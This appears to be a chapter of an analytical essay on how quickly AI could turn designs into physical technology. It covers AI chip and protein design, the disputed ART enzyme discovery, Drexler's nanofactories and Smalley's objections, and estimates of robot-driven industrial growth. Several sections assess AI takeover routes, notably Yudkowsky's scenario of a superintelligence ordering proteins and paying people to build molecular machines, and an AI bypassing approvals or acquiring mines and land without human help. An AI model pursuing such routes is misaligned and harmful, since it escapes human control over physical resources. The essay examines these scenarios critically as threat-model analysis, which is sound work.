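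Much of chip design works in a similar way, because the design exists only on a computer until a factory makes the chip. Engineers describe the chip's logic in something like a programming language, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Other programs check that the layout matches the description and that signals arrive on time. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's upcoming AI chips. The change was small, and Google's engineers, who had designed the rest of the chip, checked the new circuit before accepting it.

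The start-up Verkor went further in 2026, when its agent turned a 219-word description into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. People supplied the description, the software tools and the design rules. The rules came from an academic kit that imitates a modern manufacturing process but no factory uses, so the processor's speed of 1.48 gigahertz is a calculated figure.

Computer checks miss many errors even in this well-understood field. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 per cent of chip projects got a chip fit for production from their first manufacturing attempt. One reason is that a chip has too many possible states to test them all. A circuit with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers can prove some properties for all the states at once, but they test most of a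 large chip on a sample of states. Checks also compare the design only with its specification, so a chip that perfectly implements a mistaken specification will pass. Better AI would probably catch more errors before manufacturing, which would be valuable because each new attempt takes months in the factory.

### Designs with a good simulator

Simulation can reduce the need for physical tests, but a simulator covers only the effects that its makers put into it. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner and only 11 for the 787, a generation later, because computers could by then simulate airflow well. But a ground test in 2009 showed that the joint between the 787's wing and body needed strengthening, and in 2013 regulators grounded the whole fleet after batteries overheated.

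Simulators for biological molecules are newer and less reliable. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, and other programs propose sequences for a desired shape. Anthropic tested how well Claude could use such programs to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do.

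In one version of the test, Claude had 48 hours to work on all the targets together and could use up to 12,500 hours of time on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running about 260 chips throughout. It chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran the specialist programs and ranked the results. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Across all versions of the test, 354 of 1,320 designs worked, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 23 and 35 per cent, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent.

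People had contributed a great deal before Claude started. Researchers had written specialist programs trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and Anthropic's staff had written instructions as long as a short book. After that, the staff did little except approve requests, keep the computers running and order the finished designs.

Nearly three-quarters of the designs still failed, although Claude had selected all of them as promising. None of the 90 designs for one smooth-surfaced bacterial protein clearly bound to it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded with a protein involved in inflammation on which several expert groups had failed, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic does not know why. A success rate of one in four is still very useful, because a laboratory can test thirty candidates together and keep the best. The AI cut the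 design work from weeks to a day or two, but the laboratory tests still take weeks, and a good binder is only the first step towards a drug.

### The disputed enzyme system

Evolution has already tested an enormous number of molecules, so an AI can also look among them for a useful one instead of designing one. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced such a find, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The researchers had asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

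One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of the enzymes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* and found that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA while the virus carrying them infects a bacterium. Human scientists carried out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

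Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key parts with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic replies in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists cannot access them. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he cannot show that anyone took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas similarly pointed out that four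 of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, partly because Anthropic did not describe the exact prompts it used. It matters a great deal for assigning credit and judging how independently the agents worked, but less for judging how quickly AI can create technology, because nobody yet knows what ART does. Biologists will have to find that out through experiments that take longer than the 21-hour search.

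### Designs that need slow trials

Robots can speed up some experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, the laboratory's robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40 per cent. Ginkgo's staff had built the laboratory, and they kept it supplied and improved the procedure during the experiment. The result covers only one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

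This task suits robots because every test uses the same few movements. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology also involves fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that robots are not close to doing them.

Even a perfect automated laboratory, running thousands of tests side by side, could not shorten tests that take a long time because of what they measure. Drug trials are the clearest example. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) gives 10 to 15 years as the typical time to develop a drug. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. This work took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. The first trial designed to show signs of a benefit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Among its 71 patients, lung capacity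 over 12 weeks rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. If AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, these results could have come about 18 months sooner, but larger trials would still have to follow.

Doctors can sometimes use a treatment before such trials. In October 2026 the company Radical Numerics said that doctors had given a patient AI-designed viruses that attack bacteria, because the infection had resisted every other treatment. TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed the outcome. A single case without a control group would be weak evidence anyway. An AI that ignored the law could skip the approvals, but it would still lack the knowledge that trials produce.

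### Drexler's proposal

The fastest takeover scenarios rely on molecular manufacturing, which would let an AI avoid slow factories. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would position reactive molecules precisely and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis, replaced assemblers with a more detailed concept of a desktop factory.

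In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and chemists choose conditions that favor the reaction they want. Drexler's machines would instead hold a molecule at the end of a tiny arm and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built. The molecule should react only at that spot, and most unwanted reactions should not occur because the molecules involved would never meet. Conveyors would carry the parts to larger arms, which would join them into larger parts. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that would take in simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, along with electricity and cooling, and produce objects made of stiff, diamond-like material.

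The arms are supposed to be fast because they are small. An arm one metre long that moves at a metre a second makes about one stroke a second, so an arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, would make about a million. The arms would also have to be extremely accurate. If a part takes a million steps, an error rate of one in a million steps would leave only 37 per cent of parts perfect, while a rate of one in a billion would leave 99.9 per cent perfect.

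### The exchange with Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an open letter from Drexler and the three letters that followed.

Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control every atom near the site of a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine has to position only the whole molecule. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells.

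Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where a machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, and so cannot make steel, copper, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented Smalley's agreement as a concession. It was one, but his condition that the chemistry happen in water would rule out most of what Drexler wanted to build.

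Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would be dry, computer-controlled systems with spare parts to cope with breakdowns, and would build on chemistry that already produces metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. As they react, all their atoms must move along a particular path, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide so many atoms. He argued that something shaped like an enzyme has to surround them, which requires a liquid. He suspected that the reactions an arm could perform reliably made up "a very, very short list".

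Smalley's objection about fingers fails because Drexler's design does not use them. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that some enzymes work in other liquids. But Smalley's objection about reaction paths is serious. Drexler advised choosing other conditions or another product if a reaction goes wrong. This assumes that enough reactions will work, and he could not point to a tested set. A small set might be enough, however, since living things build their proteins from about twenty kinds of amino acid, joined by one kind of bond.

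### The 2006 review and today's molecular machines

Both Drexler and the US Congress had asked for an independent review of molecular manufacturing. The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, published one in *A Matter of Size* (2006). *A Matter of Size* concluded that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that engineers would eventually achieve. It did not call the systems impossible, but it could not say which line of research would lead to them, and it recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experimental demonstrations.

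Progress since then has been slow. The nanofactory's supporters hoped to see one on sale by 2030, but have published mostly calculations. Researchers have long been able to move single atoms with the extremely sharp tip of a scanning probe microscope, but controlled reactions are difficult because the tip's exact shape is usually unknown. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes specially made molecules on a surface that reveal the tip's shape and can also react with it. The researchers used them to remove hydrogen atoms from the tip repeatedly. Drexler proposed this kind of reaction, but it is still a long way from building an object.

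Chemists have also made molecular machines that work in liquids. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built one that picks up three amino acids in a fixed order and joins them into a chain, taking about twelve hours for each. A bacterial ribosome can add as many as about twenty amino acids a second and can follow any sequence of instructions. Other groups have built walkers and motors from DNA, and cages from newly designed proteins. One of these cages carries the active part of a licensed Covid vaccine. The best molecular machines available in 2026 still come from living cells.

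### Yudkowsky's scenario

In 2008 Yudkowsky described how a superintelligent AI might get from such beginnings to Drexler's machines without a laboratory of its own. In his scenario, the AI designs some proteins, orders them from companies that make molecules for customers, and persuades or pays someone to combine them. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that accepts instructions and builds a better one, and after a few generations the AI has full molecular manufacturing. He imagined this taking about a week after the AI could first work out how proteins fold. He repeated the scenario in 2022 as a "lower-bound model", the least he would expect a sufficiently powerful intelligence to be able to do.

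This resembles the route Drexler recommended in 2003, which also starts with molecular machines in liquid and uses each generation to gain more control over the next. But Drexler thought it would require a long, coordinated engineering effort. Yudkowsky's version replaces most of that effort with prediction, and assumes that the AI can predict:

1. how each new protein will fold;
2. how many different proteins will fit together when an ordinary person combines them;
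3. whether the assembled machine will do what it is supposed to do, over and over, without breaking;
4. whether a machine that works in water can build the dry, stiff parts of its successors.

AI now does the first of these well for many proteins, but not all. The second is harder, even with parts that evolution has already shaped. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on vaults, hollow protein shells in animal cells whose function nobody knows. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) explains that Claude helped choose 44 genes from simpler organisms that seemed likely to produce such shells. Scientists put the genes into bacteria. Only 15 yielded protein they could purify, and only 7 of those proteins formed shells. One kind of shell contained 96 copies of its protein, whereas a human vault contains 78.

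Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes a bioinformatician who thinks the work relied at least as much on traditional experiments as on AI. Some of the genes may have failed only because the bacteria were unsuitable hosts. A vault is also a container with no moving parts.

A machine also needs all its essential parts to work together. The table shows the chance that they do if the AI cannot test them separately and each part succeeds or fails independently.

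| Chance that each part works as predicted | 10 parts | 50 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 in 500,000 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The first row uses the overall success rate from Anthropic's binder designs, and binding to a target is easier than working as part of a machine. The AI in the scenario would therefore need to predict far more reliably than today's systems do. But if it could test the parts, even a 27 per cent success rate would be high enough in most cases, because thirty candidates for each part would nearly always include one that works.

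Smalley's objection applies to the fourth assumption. Protein machines work in liquid, usually water, while the machines that are meant to be much stronger than living cells would be made of materials like diamond. Nobody has shown a series of reactions that leads from one to the other.

### The critics' case and the reply

Simulation is the obvious substitute for experiments, but accurately simulating chemical reactions takes a lot of computing time. With one of the most trusted methods, the time rises with the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long. Faster methods are less accurate, and a small error in the energy of a reaction can change the predicted product.

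Other critics doubt that the end product would be as powerful as the scenario requires. *grey goo is unlikely* examines how tiny self-copying machines are supposed to outperform living cells. They could not melt material as a 3D printer does, because large temperature differences do not last at that scale. If they contained a rare element, they would struggle to find enough of it to copy themselves, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae. A reply to Yudkowsky about biological materials adds that evolution uses rotating machinery where rotation helps, as in the motors that drive swimming bacteria. If so, cells may be closer to the best possible design than he assumes, although steel and silicon chips were never available to evolution.

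Yudkowsky has several answers. He recalls that critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without a gigantic computer, and that they stopped raising this objection after AlphaFold did it. He also thinks people greatly underestimate how much a perfect reasoner could infer from little evidence. In a 2008 essay, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Finally, he says that the scenario is only an illustration, and that refuting it doesn't make people safe because a mind much cleverer than his would find a better method.

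AlphaFold's success is a reason to be careful about calling a prediction impossible. But as Scripps News notes, its strength comes from specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so it shows that old experiments can make new ones of the same kind unnecessary. No comparable collection exists for the reactions in Drexler's factories. An AI could try to create one by simulation. *Open Molecules 2025* did this for ordinary molecules, with more than 100 million quantum calculations. A model trained on such data is much faster than the calculations, but it also learns their errors. The data are limited in the webcam example too. Even if an AI considered Einstein's theory, three frames of a falling apple could not show whether Einstein or Newton was right.

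The last answer is the hardest to test because showing that any particular method fails would not refute it. We can reasonably expect a superintelligence to have ideas that nobody has thought of. But Yudkowsky chose this example because Drexler had analysed it in unusual detail, so serious doubts about it should at least slightly lower our confidence in rapid manufacture by unknown methods.

An AI could also test its designs instead of trying to get everything right the first time. If it had money, it could order tests as easily as it ordered proteins, from companies like the two that tested Claude's binders. Each round would take weeks, and the customer would have to explain what the tests were for. Later rounds would be harder to arrange, because no company offers to test parts for a nanofactory.

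## Factories that build factories

Once an AI has a working design, the product still has to be manufactured. The AI could order from existing factories, as companies do now, but the claim that it could take over manufacturing requires production without human help. Machines would have to run and repair the factories and, for production to grow quickly, build new ones. If they could do all this, the number of human workers would no longer limit production. The result could be an industrial explosion, a rapid rise in output as robots and factories build more robots and factories.

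### From von Neumann's machine to a factory on the Moon

In the 1940s von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes his "universal constructor" as a machine that can copy itself if it has instructions, materials and energy. If the machine must carry a complete description of itself, that description seems to have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the instructions twice. A constructor follows them to build the new machine, then a separate device copies them without interpreting them and puts the copy into the new machine. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

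Von Neumann's machine finds its parts floating around it. In 1980, participants in a NASA summer study tried to design a factory that would have to make its parts from rock. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes their design, an automated factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. One section would dig up and refine lunar soil, and another would turn the refined materials into parts for either a new factory or products for people.

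The "seed", the equipment sent from Earth, was to have a mass of 100 tons. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the planners thought NASA could plausibly launch that much. The factory was meant to copy itself in one year. If every factory did so each year, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years, with a total mass of about 102,000 tons. NASA never built the factory.

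The planners' main technical worry was closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. To prove full closure, engineers would have to list everything in the factory, including every screw and spring, and show that the factory could make each item in the right numbers within the year. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the factory must make all the tools needed to make those parts, and that it needs closure of information as well as matter and energy. Information is the easiest to bring in from outside. Freitas and Merkle note that people on Earth could have operated the lunar factory by remote control. An AI in a distant data centre could do the same.

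### The last few per cent

*Space Solar Power Review* contains a plan for a factory with 90 per cent closure, which would still need to import a tenth of the mass of each copy from Earth. The table applies different levels of closure to a 100-ton factory.

| Closure by mass | Imports needed for ten doublings | Copies a year if Earth sends 100 tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tons | 10 |
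| 99% | 1,023 tons | 100 |
| 99.9% | 102 tons | 1,000 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports |

If the supply of imports stays the same, the factories can add only a fixed number of copies each year, however many factories exist, so growth stops being exponential. Whoever supplies the imports can also stop the growth by ending shipments.

The missing parts are usually those that take the longest chain of other machines to make. A computer chip weighs a few grams, but making an advanced one requires extremely pure chemicals, very clean rooms and a lithography machine with about 100,000 parts, which weighs more than the lunar seed. To make its own chips, the factory would need such a machine, the machines that polish its mirrors, and the machines that make those. Each of these machines adds to the list of parts the factory has to make.

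Designers have tried to get around this. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes lunar robots that use electromechanical relays and vacuum tubes instead of chips, because a factory could easily make relays and tubes from local materials. Such electronics would be bulky and far too slow to run a modern AI model. Some successors to *Replicating systems concepts* also use smaller seeds. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), a 10-tonne seed grows to 100 tonnes before it starts to copy itself.

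On Earth, whether a manufacturing system has closure, meaning that it makes all its own parts, depends on where one draws its boundary. The world economy does, with the help of billions of workers. A car plant makes only a small share of what it uses and buys the rest, so an AI that controlled a fully automated one would still depend on thousands of suppliers. If the AI controlled every necessary industry, it would already have enormous power.

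### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider the economy as a whole. Robots and other machines in many factories would make parts for one another and together be able to reproduce the whole system, though they do not expect any single robot to copy itself. They describe their work as a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. They expect three stages, which overlap in practice.

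#### People directed by AI

Even without better robots, AI could make physical work more productive by directing people. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow what they do, advise them as they work and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold from three factors:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
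- **Better firms, about 3 times.** Firms well above the average, by two standard deviations, are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** People whose office work AI had taken over would move to physical jobs.

These multiply to 12, which they round down. The factor for firms looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller gain in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from its inputs than an average one, and that AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories. The rest of the gap reflects prices, location and measurement errors. Doubling the number of workers also won't double output unless they have more machines and materials.

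A critic in the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* thought its estimate of the gain from raising all workers to the level of the best might be too low. Davidson and Hadshar assume that workers' ability follows a bell curve, but the gain would be larger if a few workers are many times better than the rest.

#### Robots that build robots

The next stage begins when robots can do all physical work. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, assuming today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

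The approach Davidson and Hadshar trust more is to estimate how quickly factories could pay for more factories. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for each dollar's worth of buildings and equipment they used. If all that value took the form of new factories, a factory would take about two years to produce another. This leaves out the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think that matters less than the ability of automated factories to run day and night. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

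Their other approach starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But robot makers would soon run out of existing factories and have to build new ones, and building anything very quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers.

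The second calculation also overvalues a robot's work by using today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. If there were billions of robots, an extra hour of work would be worth much less. Davidson and Hadshar also state the result inconsistently, as "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the last doubling in the number of robots took six years.

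Both approaches assume that the robots' owners reinvest everything. In the discussion, Davidson pointed out that only about 20 per cent of today's output goes into investment, and at this rate each doubling would take five times as long.

#### Very small machines

For the last stage, Davidson and Hadshar look at how fast animals multiply. Two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, which is roughly one doubling a day, while rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. They conclude that very small machines might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks.

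The appendix checks this with experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry produces more. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar think robot costs will halve after between one and five. If robots cost half as much to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

They then estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots as efficient as the human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the 100,000 humanoids they assume people have made so far. By the time there were that many, the doubling time would have fallen from a year to a few days on the cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the optimistic one. No factory can copy itself in under a second, so the optimistic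 result mainly shows that the curves cannot continue that far.

The flies are also a questionable comparison. A commenter pointed out that animals eat food that already contains many of the molecules they need, whereas factories have to start with ore. The commenter estimated that making a kilogram of machinery takes about 100 times as much energy as making a kilogram of animal. A fly, like von Neumann's machine, has its parts all around it. Algae grow from sunlight, water, air and a few minerals and can still double within hours, so the objection does not rule out fast growth. But algae cannot make steel or carry electricity over long distances.

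Another commenter objected that the animals show how fast doubling can be, not the fastest it could be, so machines might double even faster. Davidson agreed that he was wrong to call days or weeks an upper bound, but answered that doubling quickly is not enough, and that it is unclear whether fruit flies have the physical and mental abilities to rebuild an economy.

### From 5 million robots to 5 billion

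The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, so there are probably a little over 5 million now. Ten doublings would bring 5 million to about 5 billion, somewhat more than one robot for every two people.

At a constant rate of one doubling a year, ten doublings take ten years. Suppose instead that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as it would if robots followed the experience curve of the whole economy. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The tenth takes about six and a half weeks, for a total of 5.4 years. The table shows how much the total time depends on the length of the first doubling.

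| Time for the first doubling | Constant growth rate | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 27 years |
| 8 years, the pace of 2024 | 80 years | 43 years |

The accelerating column shows hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes one year, the number of robots would be infinite after six years, so the rule has to fail before then. It may fail before the tenth doubling, because that doubling would allow only six and a half weeks to build a factory.

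Converting existing factories could make the start of robot production much faster. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the factories that now make about 90 million cars a year could be converted to make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. Without new factories, making 5 billion robots would take fifty years at the lower rate and five years at the higher. American car makers switched to making aircraft in the Second World War, but they already knew that the aircraft worked.

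### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates depend on a few averages. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of machinery need steel. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points.

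Von Neumann, who had designed the self-copying machine, also found a way to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder applies this method to an economy in which machines do all the work but technology is otherwise the same as in 2017. The growth rates used in this table come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Factories run around the clock except during maintenance, and each row adds an assumption to those above it.

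| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years |
| The economy has to build the robots and chips that replace workers | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use and buildings take six months | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

These results roughly support Davidson and Hadshar's first doubling time, and they cover the whole supply chain. But today's economy doesn't produce the mix of goods that would allow the fastest growth. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output and would have to be about 17 per cent. Binder therefore expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

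Growth could also be faster than in the table. Today's factories use expensive equipment to save labour, which makes less sense if robots are cheap. Binder calculates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories use methods from as far back as 1947 for some goods, leave out offices and other things that only human workers need, and build equipment that wears out sooner. This assumes that regulatory approval takes no time.

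Other models give slower growth. 80,000 Hours cites one by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise growth to 30 per cent a year, a doubling every two and a half years or slightly more.

Binder's calculation depends on AI and robots being able to do the work. He argues that a few exceptions would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works only if people can learn the task and are willing to do it. Jones and Tonetti find that slowly improving tasks, or "weak links", have held back growth in the past, and that growth continued because new machines kept taking over more of them. A reader who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very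 little evidence of how likely it is.

### Waiting for mines and factories

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Mines take longer. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a critic cited averages of more than ten years to find a deposit and show it is worth mining, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction.

The reply was that a three-year wait does not limit the economy to one doubling every three years. If robots double every year, their owners can start building eight times as many mines now, ready for the robots that will exist in three years. A simple equation from Binder's series confirms this. If capital would grow at a rate k without any delay, and new capital takes τ years to come into use, the actual growth rate λ satisfies

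λ = k × e^(−λτ)

The table compares an economy in which k is 1 per year with one that is ten times as productive.

| Delay | Doubling time, k = 1 | Doubling time, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 8 months |
| 5 years | 31 months | 15 months |

With a five-year delay, the first economy still doubles every 31 months. But delays greatly reduce the benefit of better technology. With a one-year delay, making the economy ten times as productive makes it grow only about three times as fast.

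The equation also describes an economy that has already been growing this way for some time. At the beginning, none of the extra mines are open, so the first robots have to use metal from existing mines, stocks and scrap. Smarter planning can't shorten the wait for the first new mines unless construction becomes faster.

### Minerals and energy

Most minerals seem unlikely to stop the early doublings. Five billion robots weighing 100 kilograms each would total 500 million tonnes, about a quarter of the world's annual steel output. Their factories and power stations would need much more material. But Binder calculates that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly. As copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines use up the best deposits, he expects them to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne.

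Oil is a tighter limit, because building enough equipment to make the economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to about 18. Binder's model includes only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this was not nearly enough.

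Solar power has a more basic limit, its energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. One of Davidson and Hadshar's critics cited payback times of one to four years for today's panels and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year.

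Binder's own estimate of the doubling time for today's solar industry, including its suppliers, is about 1.6 years. Even if all the energy from the panels went into making more of them, capacity would take at least 13 months to double. Today's panels are heavy because they have to last for decades. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers thin panels that last only a year, with storage and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. They would generate as much energy as was used to make them in about ten days. After allowing for factories and delays, Binder finds that such a system could double in about two weeks.

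The calculation is for equipment that nobody has built. The panels would use perovskite, a promising material that manufacturers have not yet used on the required scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Binder also doubts that complex products such as robots and chips could multiply as quickly as panels.

By his figures, a robot using ordinary technology draws about 1 kilowatt. If each robot needs as much computing as his central estimate for a human brain, one server with eight AI chips can control about 30 robots, and 5 billion robots would need around 170 million servers. The robots and servers together would use about 7 terawatts, roughly twice as much electricity as the world now generates. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so the number of servers is very uncertain.

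### Chips and permits

Some of Binder's readers think advanced chips could be the main obstacle, perhaps to the fourth doubling if not the first. He replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could spare the resources to expand the chip industry early. He also said he had not studied the question in detail, and that his tables might hide a bottleneck because they combine chips with other products.

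The fact that chips make up a small share of the cost does not show that chip production can grow quickly. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and its suppliers would have to expand before it could. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers. If those were good enough to control robots, the advanced chips could be reserved for the most capable AI systems.

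A government can refuse permits, but Binder thinks that stopping an industrial explosion this way would be very hard, because a country or state that allowed it would become far richer than its neighbours. This is a good reason to expect some government to permit automated factories. It applies less to an AI acting without human help, which would need land, power lines and mines in places where people can see them.

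### Robots in 2026

Most of the world's 5 million industrial robots are arms that repeat programmed movements. Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimates that makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, and IDC, another research firm, estimates about 18,000. Most were Chinese. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and that Tesla aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

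Robots with modern AI can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoid robots from the company Figure spent part of 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. This work is useful, but it is one task in a place that people had prepared for it. Running a factory also means finding out why a machine has stopped, replacing a worn bearing and dealing with a delivery of the wrong bolts.

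Binder argues that control is the main thing missing. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so a machine can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. He expects that an AI will be able to operate robots if it can do every job a person can do remotely. The argument is convincing for jobs that people already do by remote control, but weaker for work that relies on touch, such as feeding a cable through a narrow gap, because few robot hands are nearly as sensitive as a human hand.

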